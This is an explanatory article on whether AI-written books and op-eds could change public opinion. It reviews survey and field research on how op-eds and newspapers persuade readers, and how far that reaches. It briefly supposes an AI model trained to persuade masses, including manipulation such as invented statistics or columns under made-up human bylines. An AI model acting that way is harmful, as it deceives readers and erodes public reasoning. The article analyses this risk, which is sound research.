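# Can AI-written books and op-eds change public opinion?

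## The question and how changes of opinion are measured

Books and newspaper columns have long been used for political persuasion, and some readers change their minds after reading them. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write both, and developers can give a finished model further training (post-training) to make its output more persuasive. Whether such writing can change public opinion depends on two things that are easily confused: how much a text changes its readers' views, and how many people read it.

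The strongest form of the worry is that a company, a government or a movement could train a model to persuade, and that the model would write better books and op-eds than any human author can. (Op-eds are opinion articles by outside contributors to a newspaper, usually 600 to 1,000 words.) Readers would believe that they were weighing an argument, and large numbers of them would move gradually towards whatever view the model's owner had picked, for example on a war or on immigration.

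Versions of this worry are older than ChatGPT. *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) opens with a forecast by the cryptographer Wei Dai of systems that could find the most convincing arguments for any conclusion and any target audience. Kokotajlo expected something milder, with slow progress, improving defences and a moderate decline in how well societies reason together. The best-known statement is a post of 25 October 2023 by Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. He expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", possibly with very strange outcomes (reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*).

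Altman predicted an ability without naming a medium or an audience, so an AI system could fulfil his prediction in private conversation without changing any newspaper reader's mind. Researchers have also tested the prediction most directly in conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared AI systems with professional canvassers and championship debaters.

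*Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) tries to explain how an AI's ability to persuade could change opinion on a mass scale. Ordinarily, some people come round to an idea and then persuade others. A system that could persuade millions directly would skip that chain, and opinion might change en masse before political institutions had time to adjust. The paper also cites two influential books written without AI. *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's book on pesticides, contributed to the eventual ban on DDT. Upton Sinclair wrote *The Jungle* to win support for socialism, but the public demanded food safety standards instead, so a book can have a large effect that its author didn't intend.

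### Persuasion, manipulation and the kinds of influence

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as any influence on a belief or action that the person could, at least in theory, resist. This excludes threats, which count as coercion. The paper divides persuasion into two kinds. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's own decision-making, and it includes deception, the planting of false beliefs. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) limits persuasion to giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation as something separate. The broader definition is more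 practical for measuring opinion, for a reason explained below.

Philosophers have not settled what manipulation is. Most accounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) treat it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Writers can hardly pressure readers through a printed page, but they can trick them, for instance by inventing a statistic. True statements are a harder case, because an accurate text may still manipulate readers through its choice of facts. The encyclopedia entry raises this worry about nutrition labels, and it applies with more force to a 900-word argument for one side. Some philosophers hold that a hidden intention is enough to make influence manipulative. On that view, an AI-written column under an invented human name would be suspect even if every sentence in it were true, because readers could not tell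 who was trying to influence them, or why.

El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who, in the same session, cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client about their body. Much opinion journalism is similarly mixed.

The usual measurements also don't distinguish honest persuasion from manipulation. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) separate process harm, the wrong done by trying to subvert someone's reasoning whether or not the attempt succeeds, from outcome harm, which depends on whether the person changes a belief or behaviour to their own detriment. To track outcomes, they record changes in belief and behaviour, and they call the result "persuasive efficacy" because it may reflect both honest and manipulative cues. A reader's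 answer on a questionnaire could move from 3 to 5 because of a good argument or a fabricated quotation, and someone has to read the text to find out which.

Changing an opinion is also different from strengthening one. A column that makes firm supporters firmer has not changed anyone's opinion, although it may lead them to vote. For decades scholars thought that mass communication mostly strengthened opinions. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009), a survey of the field by two economists, quotes the communication researcher Joseph Klapper's 1960 judgement that it was more likely to reinforce existing opinions than to change them. Agenda-setting is another kind of influence, in which writing makes people regard a subject as important, whatever they think should be done about it. If a reader who had never considered water policy now ranks it among the country's main problems, asking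 whether they support a particular water bill may not detect that change.

### From a questionnaire to a treatment effect

Researchers can use a survey experiment to estimate how a text changes opinions. They recruit participants, usually online, and a computer randomly assigns each one to a treatment group, which reads the text, or a control group, which reads nothing or something unrelated. Everyone then answers the same question. Because assignment is random, the two groups should have nearly the same average opinion beforehand, so the difference between their average answers afterwards estimates the text's treatment effect. The groups can still differ by chance, though less so as they grow, so researchers report a margin of error with the estimate. Random assignment is more reliable than comparing people who happened to read a column with people who did not, because readers of *The Wall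 Street Journal*'s opinion page, for example, differed from everyone else before they opened it.

The measured effect of a text is the combined effect of everything on the page. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, the political scientist Coppock (2021) distinguishes persuasive information, which is facts and arguments meant to move an attitude in a particular direction, from group cues, which tell people which groups support what. A senator's op-ed contains both, because the byline reveals the senator's party. To measure the effect of the argument alone, an experimenter has to vary the byline separately.

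Studies commonly measure changes of opinion in three units. A scale point is one step on an answer scale, such as 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly favour). A percentage point is one per cent of people changing sides. The standard deviation (SD) describes how widely opinions are spread, and dividing an effect by it allows a rough comparison between studies with different scales. These units can give different results, as an invented example shows. Suppose ten people read nothing, ten read column A and ten read column B. All answer on a 1-to-7 scale, and an answer of 5 or more counts as support.

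| | No column | Column A | Column B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 7, 7 |
| Average | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Share in support | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| Effect in scale points | – | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Effect in SDs | – | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Effect in percentage points | – | 10 | 0 |

(The SD of the answers in the first group is about 1.8, and 0.2 divided by 1.8 is 0.11. A real study would need hundreds of people in each group before anyone should believe a difference this size.) Column A moved one undecided person to support and made one opponent less opposed. Column B also made one opponent less opposed, but the other person it moved was already a supporter, who went from 6 to 7. The columns are equally persuasive by the average, but only A increased the number of supporters. There is no fixed conversion between the units,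 though Coppock's rule of thumb is that a "small" effect is something like five percentage points, or a tenth of an SD.

Persistence is the fraction of the effect that remains at a later measurement. To measure it, researchers ask the same participants the same question again, ten days or a month later. If the effect of 0.2 scale points in column A had fallen to 0.1 by then, persistence would be one half. Some participants don't complete the follow-up, which makes any remaining effect harder to distinguish from noise. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* discusses one experiment in which only about half the sample completed the second survey.

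### Assigned exposure and ordinary life

Participants in a survey experiment read the text because the study asks them to. This is called assigned exposure, and people rarely read this way outside a survey. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses political scientist John Zaller's two-step account of persuasion, in which a voter must receive a message before accepting or rejecting it. The paper argues that most research on AI persuasion measures acceptance and takes reception for granted. Its own survey participants had to watch a campaign video and were told to pay careful attention to it, conditions that few campaigners will ever have.

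A field experiment keeps the random assignment and gives up the captive audience. Researchers might send a newspaper or a leaflet to randomly chosen households and nothing to the others, then compare how the two sets of people vote or what they tell a pollster. Many of the recipients will throw the thing away. The raw difference between the groups therefore mixes the power of the message with the chance that anyone looked at it, and DellaVigna and Gentzkow use a formula to pull the two apart. Their persuasion rate, *f*, is the percentage of people who change their behaviour among those who receive a message and were not already doing what it asks:

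*f* = 100 × (*y*T − *y*C) / (*e*T − *e*C) × 1 / (1 − *y*0)

Here *y*T and *y*C are the shares of the treatment and control groups who take the action being measured, *e*T and *e*C are the shares who received the message, and *y*0 is the share who would have taken the action without a message. DellaVigna and Gentzkow give the made-up example of a mailing that urges people to vote and raises turnout by only one percentage point. If 10 per cent of the treatment group received the mailing and 80 per cent would have voted anyway, then *f* = 100 × 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2) = 50, which means the mailing persuaded half of the people it could have persuaded. When researchers cannot tell how many people received or read a message, DellaVigna and Gentzkow assume that everybody did, so the persuasion rate they report is a lower bound.

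Anyone worried about public opinion has the opposite problem. They may know from a survey experiment how persuasive a text is, and want to know what it would do to a country. Turning the equation round (with *f* now as a fraction) gives the answer: *y*T − *y*C = (*e*T − *e*C) × *f* × (1 − *y*0). The first term on the right is reach, the share of a population that actually reads the text. The other two together are the change among readers. Opinions also fade, so a third factor belongs in the product:

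**shift in public opinion = reach × change among readers × persistence**

To use invented figures again, say an op-ed reaches 0.5 per cent of the adults in a country of 100 million adults, or 500,000 people. It moves 5 per cent of its readers, or 25,000 people, to the author's side, and half of them still hold that view a month later. The lasting shift is 12,500 people, or 0.0125 percentage points of the adult population. A model that wrote four times as persuasively would raise that to 50,000 people, and so would giving the original op-ed four times as many readers.

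The number of readers also limits the product. If 60 per cent of the 500,000 readers started out unpersuaded and a perfect column permanently converted all of them, the shift would be 300,000 people, or 0.3 percentage points. Better writing could not raise that figure without more readers, which is why Simon regards getting people's attention as the difficult part. The strong version of the worry therefore requires a very widely read text, or many texts that reach different people, as well as a superhuman writer.

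The "change among readers" that matters is the change among people who would choose to read the text, but experiments that assign the text measure an average over people who mostly would not. The change among willing readers could be larger than this average because they may pay closer attention, or smaller because more of them may already agree with the author. Which effect is stronger probably varies from one text to the next.

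### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes the effect of one message without opposition. In politics, citizens ordinarily face two opposing flows of communication, as in the model Zaller (1991) proposed in *Information, Values, and Opinion*. If both sides of a dispute use the same AI model to write for them, two large effects could nearly cancel, and leaving out the opposition makes the estimate too high.

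Other omissions make the estimate too low. Readers repeat an op-ed's arguments to people who never saw it, and a count of readers leaves those people out. The formula also gives every reader equal weight, yet an op-ed that persuaded forty legislative aides and a few television producers might change a law or a week's news coverage without visibly moving the polls. Researchers can study such readers separately, as Coppock and his collaborators did when they also ran one of their op-ed experiments on a sample of Washington staffers, journalists, lawyers and others with some connection to policymaking.

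A change of opinion may also have no effect on what a person does. The psychologist William McGuire divided the processing of a persuasive message into twelve steps, according to a summary by The Communication Initiative, a network for people in development communication. Exposure, attention and comprehension come early. After yielding to the argument, a person still has to store the new attitude in memory, recall it when it matters, base a decision on it and act. Most survey experiments don't measure the steps after yielding.

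### How books and op-eds differ from chats and adverts

Chen and colleagues point out that people must choose to use a chatbot, whereas a campaign can buy video adverts that viewers have to watch before they reach what they came for. Readers must choose books and op-eds too, and a book takes hours to read. A book can carry an argument too long for a thirty-second advert, with evidence and replies to objections. But it is a static message, a fixed text that does not respond to the reader. A chatbot can ask what is bothering someone and answer that, while an author has to guess the doubt in advance and give every reader the same answer.

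An editor or publisher also usually stands between the AI system and the reader. El-Sayed and colleagues gave three reasons for regarding persuasion by generative AI as a new kind of risk: the system adjusts to the user in real time, long interactions allow small and barely noticeable steps, and no human reviews most of what it produces. A printed text can't adjust to its reader in real time, though a long book may allow some of the same gradual persuasion. Whether a human reviews the text depends on how it is published. A newspaper editor can reject a column or ask who wrote it, but a self-published book may reach readers without anyone having checked it.

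## What newspaper op-eds did to readers in a randomised experiment

Modern op-ed pages date from 1970, when *The New York Times* gave outside writers the page opposite its editorials. Think tanks, companies and politicians now spend a lot of money to fill these pages. Yet almost nobody had tested whether op-eds change readers' views on policy until Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) ran two large survey experiments, reported in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) cites their result as evidence that a single op-ed can significantly shift beliefs, in discussing the risks of AI-assisted opinion writing.

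There were good reasons to expect that the op-eds wouldn't change readers' minds. Most people know little about the details of policy, so a closely argued case for a flat tax might be hard for them to follow. Officials and journalists know the details better, but they have usually heard the arguments before and often have party loyalties.

The study's sponsor, the Cato Institute, had a stake in the result. Cato is a libertarian think tank in Washington whose scholars published 944 op-eds in 2015, 73 of them in top-ten newspapers. Ekins and Kirby worked there, Cato paid the participants, and its scholars had written four of the five op-eds in the study. But Cato agreed to let the authors publish whatever they found, and they registered most of their analyses beforehand and deposited their data. A later note on Coppock's website, *Errata*, recomputes figures from those data and lists ten corrections,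 none of which changes a conclusion. Most concern sentences that didn't match the article's own tables.

### Five columns and two sets of readers

The larger experiment enrolled 3,571 people through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon site where people do small online tasks for pay. They earned a dollar for each survey. About 600 people read each op-ed, and a control group of 622 read nothing. All five pieces took libertarian positions:

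- Randal O'Toole argued in *Newsweek* that user fees, and not general taxes, should pay for Amtrak and other infrastructure.
- Richard Lindzen complained in *The Wall Street Journal* that politicians were bullying scientists who doubt "alarmist" claims about the climate.
- Senator Rand Paul, then a presidential candidate, proposed in the same paper a flat tax of roughly 14 per cent on incomes over $50,000.
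- Michael Cannon and Christopher Preble attacked the Department of Veterans Affairs in *The New York Times* and proposed vouchers for private health insurance.
- Thaya Knight defended Wall Street in *USA Today* as a useful way of getting investment to companies.

Participants saw the newspaper's logo, the headline and the byline much as the original readers had, so the results include any authority that the *Times* or a senator's name lent to the argument. Reading took two to four minutes on average. Everyone then answered four or five questions on each of the five subjects, including the four their op-ed did not cover. They answered the same questions 10 and 30 days later, without seeing the op-ed again. Of the original participants, 84 per cent returned for the second survey and 69 per cent for the third. Those who had read an op-ed were about as likely to return as those who had not.

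For the other experiment, the researchers emailed 32,498 people who work in or around politics: congressional staff, journalists, television producers, law professors, lobbyists, state legislators, and bankers. They offered no payment because many officials are not allowed to accept gifts. The survey was finished by 2,181 people, about one in fifteen, and 1,358 of them answered again ten days later. The professionals read the same op-eds except the one on climate, which the researchers dropped because they expected too few participants to support a fifth group.

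### How far the readers moved

The researchers picked one main question for each subject in advance, answered on a scale from 1 to 7. They also combined all the questions on a subject into a single score, measured in standard deviations. The table shows the immediate effect of each op-ed on readers' views of its own subject.

| Subject of op-ed | Main question, online readers (scale points) | Main question, professionals (scale points) | Combined score, online readers (SD) | Combined score, professionals (SD) |
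|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amtrak | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Climate | 0.43 | – | 0.28 | – |
| Flat tax | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Veterans | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Wall Street | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

*Errata* reports average effects on the combined score of 0.52 SD for the online readers and 0.28 SD for the professionals. Both are large for a few minutes' reading. Two of the professionals' results, 0.05 points on veterans and 0.10 SD on the flat tax, are too small to distinguish from zero.

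The op-eds had large effects, but only Senator Paul's column moved the average answer across the middle of the scale, from 3.7 in the control group to 4.6 among its readers. Knight's column raised average trust in Wall Street bankers to do the right thing from 2.6 to 3.5, which is still on the distrustful side of the midpoint. On climate, where 1 means a crisis and 7 means no problem at all, the average went from 2.8 to 3.2. The main questions on Wall Street and on veterans were also about confidence in an institution, and a reader can lose confidence in the Department of Veterans Affairs without wanting vouchers.

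The op-eds hardly changed opinions on subjects they did not discuss. The online experiment allowed 20 tests of whether an op-ed changed answers to the main question on another subject. Two were significant at the 5 per cent level, and chance alone would produce about one. Among the professionals, one of 12 such tests on the combined score was significant. So the op-eds did not simply make readers more libertarian in general. Participants could still have guessed which answer the researchers wanted on the subject they had just read about, and given it. The later surveys make this less likely to be the full explanation, because participants no longer had an op-ed in front of them, and the researchers gave about half of them a distraction to interfere with any memory of their earlier answers.

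Online, Republicans moved more than Democrats, by an average of 0.88 points against 0.58. When Coppock and colleagues tested the op-eds one at a time, however, they found clear differences between parties only for Amtrak and the flat tax, and only among the online readers. *This column will probably change your mind*, an essay by Ekins, Coppock and Kirby (2018) for *The Washington Post*, gives the figures for the Amtrak piece. Among Democrats, 55 per cent of those who had read it agreed with its author, against 42 per cent of those who had not. Among Republicans, the shares were 89 and 69 per cent. Both parties moved towards O'Toole's view, but the gap between them grew from 27 percentage points to 34.

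### Why half of the effect lasted

By day 10 the effects had shrunk to about half their original size. At day 30 they were about the same size as at day 10, although the researchers had expected them to keep shrinking. The veterans piece initially raised agreement with its authors by 28 percentage points, and a month later the difference was 14 points.

Coppock and colleagues explain this pattern by splitting the first-day effect into two parts. The first is priming. A person who has just read about waste at Amtrak has it in mind when asked about transport spending, and answers accordingly. Priming should wear off within days. The second part is information, meaning facts and arguments new to the reader, which stay available after the reader has forgotten the column. If the whole effect were priming, it should have kept falling towards zero. It levelled off, so the researchers attribute the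 remaining half to information.

The inference is plausible, but it rests on measurements at three points in time, and the experiment did not vary information and priming separately. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* also notes that an effect that depends on remembering facts should fade as people forget them. So even if information caused the effect, it is a little surprising that the effect stayed flat between days 10 and 30. Perhaps readers keep the conclusion after forgetting the facts. The political scientist Diana Mutz raised a different doubt in *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), a discussion of Coppock's later book on persuasion. She recalled old studies in which longer messages persuaded people more than shorter ones even when the extra length added nothing new, and asked how much the specific information matters. The op-ed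 experiment can't settle the question, because nobody read a shorter version of the same column.

### From half a million readers to a country

To express the effect as a share of people instead of scale points, the researchers counted anyone who scored above the control group's median as agreeing with the op-ed's author. By that definition, half of the control group agreed, compared with about 70 per cent of online readers, a gain of 20 percentage points. The gain ranged from 11 points for the climate piece to 28 for the pieces on veterans and Wall Street. Among the professionals it averaged 12 points, largely because of a 26-point gain for the Wall Street piece. The gains for the other three pieces were 10, 8 and 2 points.

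The researchers had not registered this measure in advance, and its size depends on the threshold for counting someone as agreeing. With a lower threshold, which three quarters of the control group met, the gains were 13 and 6 points. With a higher one, which only a quarter met, they were 21 and 11. Yale News' *Study shows newspaper op-eds change minds* (2018) reported that 50 per cent of non-readers agreed with the op-ed writers as if this were a finding about public opinion, rather than a result of where the threshold was set. People who crossed the threshold had become more sympathetic than the typical non-reader, but had not necessarily switched from no to yes.

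Even so, 20 points is a generous figure to carry forward. The authors put the audience of a piece in a major paper at about half a million, or 0.2 per cent of American adults. Multiplying reach by the change among readers gives

0.2% × 20 points = 0.04 percentage points,

or about 100,000 people. Half of that effect is gone within a month, which leaves 0.02 points. Coppock and colleagues reach the same 0.02 by assuming that only one reader in ten changes their mind, and they offer it as the reason why large effects in experiments can coexist with public opinion that barely moves from year to year.

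A perfect op-ed would persuade every reader. If half of its readers already agreed, it could raise agreement among them by at most 50 percentage points. Using the same figures as above, that would move public opinion by 0.2% × 50 = 0.1 percentage points. The next table compares an ordinary op-ed with a perfect one at several audience sizes, assuming an adult population of 250 million and counting only the immediate effect.

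| Readers | Share of adults | Ordinary op-ed (20-point gain) | Perfect op-ed (50-point gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.2% | 0.04 points | 0.1 points |
| 1.25 million | 0.5% | 0.1 points | 0.25 points |
| 5 million | 2% | 0.4 points | 1 point |
| 25 million | 10% | 2 points | 5 points |

A column that persuaded every reader would have two and a half times the immediate effect of an ordinary one, and five times the lasting effect if none of the converts changed their minds back. An ordinary column could match that immediate effect by reaching 1.25 million readers instead of half a million. Readership could in principle grow five-hundredfold from half a million before it included every adult. A less popular cause has more readers left to persuade, but even if a column raised support among its half a million readers from 10 to 100 per cent, support among the public would rise by only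 0.18 points.

Readership depends partly on quality, though this reasoning treats the two as separate. People share striking columns, so a writer who could reliably produce them would attract more readers as well as change more minds. But the qualities that lead someone to open an article, such as a famous byline or a controversy about it, may not be the ones that change their mind.

A persuader could also place many op-eds. Cato had 73 pieces in top-ten newspapers in 2015. If all of them had argued for the same policy, and each had reached half a million readers whom the others missed and shifted their views by a lasting 10 points, together they would have moved national opinion by about 1.5 percentage points. Those assumptions are very generous. In particular, the same subscribers would have seen many of the pieces. Space is also limited. *The New York Times* publishes two dozen guest essays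 a week, according to *Almost Persuaded* (2026), a *Columbia Journalism Review* article on the paper's opinion section.

### How good is the figure of half a million?

The audience estimate is less certain than the treatment effects. For each publication, the researchers multiplied circulation by the share of readers who look at the opinion section, then by 0.25, the number of op-eds they assumed an average opinion reader reads. For *The New York Times* this gave 2,134,150 × 0.95 × 0.25, or about 507,000. The circulation came from audited figures and the 95 per cent from the newspaper's internal survey. The researchers guessed the 0.25 and the 50 per cent they used for opinion readership at *USA Today* and *Newsweek*. With 0.1 in place of 0.25, the *Times* figure drops to about 200,000.

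By the third quarter of 2026, the *Times* had 13.8 million subscribers, 13.2 million of them digital-only, according to Press Gazette's *New York Times boosts digital subscribers by 420,000 in three months* (2026). Under the old formula, one op-ed would have 3.3 million readers, or 1.3 per cent of American adults. If it shifted those readers' views by 20 points, the immediate shift among all adults would be 0.26 percentage points, more than six times the earlier result.

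That figure is surely too high. The company also owns the puzzle Wordle and the sports site The Athletic, and many people who pay it for games or sport may never open a guest essay. Some subscribers live outside the United States. Falling traffic from other sites also lowers the figure. In TheWrap's *New York Times Faces AI Questions as Digital Subscriber Growth Shines*, the chief executive, Meredith Kopit Levien, acknowledged that changes by the large technology companies were sending fewer people to news sites, including the *Times*. The true figure for a well-placed *Times* essay is probably between half a million and 3.3 million, though without page-view data this range is little better than the original guess.

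By contrast, Gannett, which publishes *USA Today* and many local papers, cut back its opinion pages after an internal committee called them "among our least read content" and a frequent reason for cancelling subscriptions, the New Jersey Globe reported. Randy Bergmann, a former editorial page editor at one of its papers, called this journalistic malpractice, but he conceded that opinion pieces drew fewer page views than some other stories. The guess that half of *USA Today*'s readers look at the opinion section may be too high. At the *Times*, CJR found that the opinion section's videos had more potential to reach outsiders than its columns did. Some of its short documentaries have passed ten million views on YouTube.

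### The price of a changed mind

The same inputs give a price. Coppock and colleagues divide the cost of an op-ed by the number of readers times the share who change their minds. Their most favourable case is a column that costs $5,000, finds 400,000 readers and persuades 20 per cent of them:

$5,000 / (400,000 × 0.20) = 6 cents per mind.

A more cautious estimate, with a cost of $50,000, 200,000 readers and 10 per cent persuaded, comes to $2.50 per person persuaded. The paper gives 50 cents to $3 as a reasonable range, which is a judgement and does not follow directly from either calculation.

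Of the formula's inputs, only the share persuaded comes from the experiment, and it is subject to the problems with the agreement measure. The lower cost comes from the researchers' informal inquiries in Washington, where the going rate for ghost-writing and placing an op-ed was $5,000 to $25,000. The higher cost is roughly the price of an advertisement of the same size in the weekday *Times*. The formula also counts people as persuaded based on their views on the day of reading. Counting only those still persuaded a month later would double each estimate of the cost per person, to 12 cents in the best case and $5 in the cautious one.

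Op-eds cost little per mind changed, but using them to persuade people on a national scale still isn't easy. On the cautious assumptions, shifting one per cent of adults would cost $6.25 million, a small sum in American politics, but it would also take 125 op-eds, each reaching 200,000 people who hadn't read any of the others. A language model might save a client the part of the ghost-writer's fee that pays for the writing, but the rest pays for getting the piece into a newspaper.

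### Outside the survey

Participants read the op-eds because they were assigned to, and the authors accept that this probably makes their estimates an upper bound. John Sides, another of the critics in *Conversation Among Critics*, argued that survey experiments force people to consume information and that field experiments probably produce smaller effects. This objection matters less for the calculation above, which applies the effect only to people who read the column. But the calculation fails to the extent that people who choose to read a column respond differently from people assigned to read it, and the experiment cannot show whether they do.

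Newspapers often run columns on both sides of a dispute, but the researchers in the Cato study did not show participants any replies to the op-eds. *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage* (Nyhan, Porter and Wood, 2022) reports a four-round experiment that randomly varied what Americans read about climate change. Articles on the science made people's beliefs more accurate, but the gains were short-lived, and opinion pieces that cast doubt on the science "all but eliminated" them, as Porter told GW Today, his university's news site. Timing probably matters as well. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) describe earlier work in which people who met competing arguments at different times, rather than side by side, tended not to retain the earlier ones. On an issue under active debate, a persuasive op-ed may keep its effect only until readers see a persuasive op-ed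 from the other side. Half the effect in the Cato study lasted a month, but most participants probably read little more about subjects such as Amtrak's funding in that time.

All five columns were libertarian. Coppock and colleagues expect liberal or conservative op-eds to work as well, and a later experiment with articles from the other side of the climate dispute offers some support. In *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, Tohidi, Balietti and colleagues (2025) started with 3.6 million news articles and had survey participants pick out 60 that seemed most likely to persuade sceptics. They gave one each to about two thirds of 1,000 American climate sceptics, and the rest read about something else. The articles moved the sceptics' beliefs about climate change towards concern by a little over 0.2 SD. Sceptical forecasters had predicted that the articles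 would backfire, and climate advocates had predicted no effect.

That is close to the 0.28 SD effect of Lindzen's column, which was in the opposite direction, and well below the Cato study's average of 0.52. Opinions on climate may be harder to change because people have already heard so much about it. The sceptics' support for climate policies did not change on average, nor did their donations or intended behaviour. Only the weaker sceptics became more favourable to policy. The experiment used news articles of up to 500 words, not op-eds, so it is not an exact replication. But it does suggest that not every competent text on every subject will have an average effect of half an SD.

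### Readers with more influence than others

The 12-point gain among professionals may matter more than one would expect from these national totals. If 500 congressional staff read a column, a gain of that size would persuade 60 of them, possibly enough to change a bill. Coppock and colleagues cite an earlier claim that lawmakers routinely pass op-eds round during legislative debates to win each other over.

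Nothing suggests that the professionals are immune to op-eds. Guntermann and Lenz's *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* summarises a meta-analysis of parallel experiments on political elites and ordinary citizens. The two groups' responses showed a statistically significant difference in only 19 of 162 comparisons. By that standard, the op-ed study found an unusually large gap, with professionals moved significantly less than online readers on three of the four subjects tested on both groups.

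Better prose can persuade only the people who read it, and a writer who wants to move the public soon runs out of readers. But a legislative committee has few members, and a well-placed op-ed or forwarded email may reach most of them. The writer can then persuade more of them mainly by improving the argument, and persuading 30 in a hundred instead of 12 could decide a vote. If superhuman op-eds have a large effect, it is more likely to show up in legislators' votes than in opinion polls.

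There is little evidence that the op-eds would change how professionals do their jobs. The professionals in the study had volunteered, and many of those who declined were too busy or worked for employers who forbade them to take part. They answered anonymously, and nobody recorded whether any of them later drafted a clause or ran a story differently. People in these jobs also hear from lobbyists and colleagues on every side of a question that concerns them. Paying attention to an op-ed may not be enough to persuade them. According to *Errata*, the professionals spent about 31 seconds longer on the veterans column than the online readers did, though they read the other three faster. The veterans column left their confidence in the department almost unchanged.

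## Newspapers and public opinion outside the survey

Readers of an anti-European newspaper may be hostile to the European Union because the paper persuaded them, or they may already have been hostile when they chose it. To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers need something that changes who reads a newspaper for reasons unrelated to their opinions. *Tabloid Media Campaigns and Public Opinion* (Foos and Bischof, 2021) studies such a change, which followed a football disaster.

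### The boycott of *The Sun*

On 15 April 1989, 97 Liverpool supporters were fatally injured in a crush at Hillsborough stadium in Sheffield. *The Sun*, Britain's most popular tabloid, blamed the supporters and falsely reported that some of them had stolen from the dead. People across Merseyside, the county that includes Liverpool, stopped buying the paper. The boycott continued even after *The Sun* apologised in 2012. In a telephone survey in early 2021, 62 per cent of newsagents in Merseyside said they did not sell it, while about 90 per cent in the two neighbouring counties said they sold it.

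The boycott removed a large supply of anti-EU writing, although it had nothing to do with Europe. *The Sun* had opposed closer European integration for decades. In a random sample of its editorials on the subject from 1996 to 2016, coders rated 92 per cent as negative, compared with 10 per cent in the *Daily Mirror*, its main competitor.

Foos and Bischof estimated the effect using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one place with the change somewhere similar over the same period. For example, in their data, the share of people in Merseyside who said they read *The Sun* fell from 18 to 7 per cent after Hillsborough, while in the rest of northern England it did not change. The estimated effect on readership is (7 − 18) − 0 = −11 percentage points. The subtraction removes any fixed difference between the two areas and any national trend that affected both equally. It relies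 on the assumption that Merseyside would otherwise have followed the same trend as the rest of the North. Nobody can check this directly, but opinion on Europe had moved in parallel in the two areas before 1989.

The opinion data come from British Social Attitudes, a yearly survey of a new sample of people, which asked whether Britain should stay in the European Community, later the EU. Between 1985 and 2004, the boycott reduced support for leaving by between 7 and 17 percentage points, depending on the statistical model. The preferred estimate is 11 points, from a model that lets each constituency follow its own trend. Its margin of error is wide, from about 5 to 18 points, partly because the survey reached only a few dozen people in Merseyside in a typical year.

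Voting records support the same conclusion. Between Britain's 1975 and 2016 referendums on European membership, the anti-European share of the vote rose 8 to 9 points less in Merseyside than elsewhere in the North.

### Other explanations for Merseyside

Foos and Bischof consider three other things that could have made Merseyside friendlier to Europe. The first is the rise of the Labour Party, which supported membership in its 1987 and 1992 manifestos. But Labour's gains in Merseyside came mainly in the 1980s and after 2010, and the result held when they compared people with the same party loyalties. The second is EU money, but Merseyside became a priority region for EU funds only in 1994, after most of the fall in Euroscepticism. The third is industrial decline, which hit Liverpool hardest in the 1970s and early 1980s. The city's economy did not start growing again until the 2000s. The result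 also held when they accounted for how easily people's jobs could move abroad.

Many former *Sun* readers switched to the *Mirror*, which supported membership, but its arguments are unlikely to explain much of the fall in Euroscepticism. From 1996 to 2000 the *Mirror* published one editorial that mentioned European integration, while *The Sun* published 62. The fall was also largest among unskilled and semi-skilled workers, who had been the most likely to read *The Sun* before the boycott.

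The effects of the disaster itself are harder to rule out. Hillsborough and its coverage may have turned people in Merseyside against the police, the government and the London press. Some may have come to distrust any cause that *The Sun* supported, even if they had never read its editorials. The boycott began so soon after the disaster that a before-and-after comparison can't separate these reactions from the effect of no longer reading the paper.

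The estimate is also surprisingly large. *The Sun* lost 11 per cent of the Merseyside public as readers, and support for leaving fell by 11 percentage points. If only the lost readers had changed their views, all of them must have supported leaving and then stopped, but some had never supported it. The op-eds in the Cato study shifted their readers' opinions by a lasting 10 points or so. Withholding one such column from 11 per cent of the public would change overall opinion by about 1.1 points (11% × 10).

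Years of coverage could well shift opinion more than one column does, and people who never bought *The Sun* may have heard its stories from people who did. Even so, part of the 11 points is probably noise or has another cause. An effect nearer the bottom of the range, around 5 points, is more plausible and would still be very large for a single newspaper.

### Free newspapers in Virginia

In *Does the Media Matter?*, Gerber, Karlan and Bergan (2009) studied 3,347 households in a Virginia county outside Washington that subscribed to neither of the capital's two main papers. In autumn 2005, about a month before the state elected a governor, they randomly assigned 965 households a free ten-week subscription to the liberal-leaning *Washington Post*, 950 one to the conservative *Washington Times*, and the rest no paper. A week after the election, 1,081 people answered a follow-up survey.

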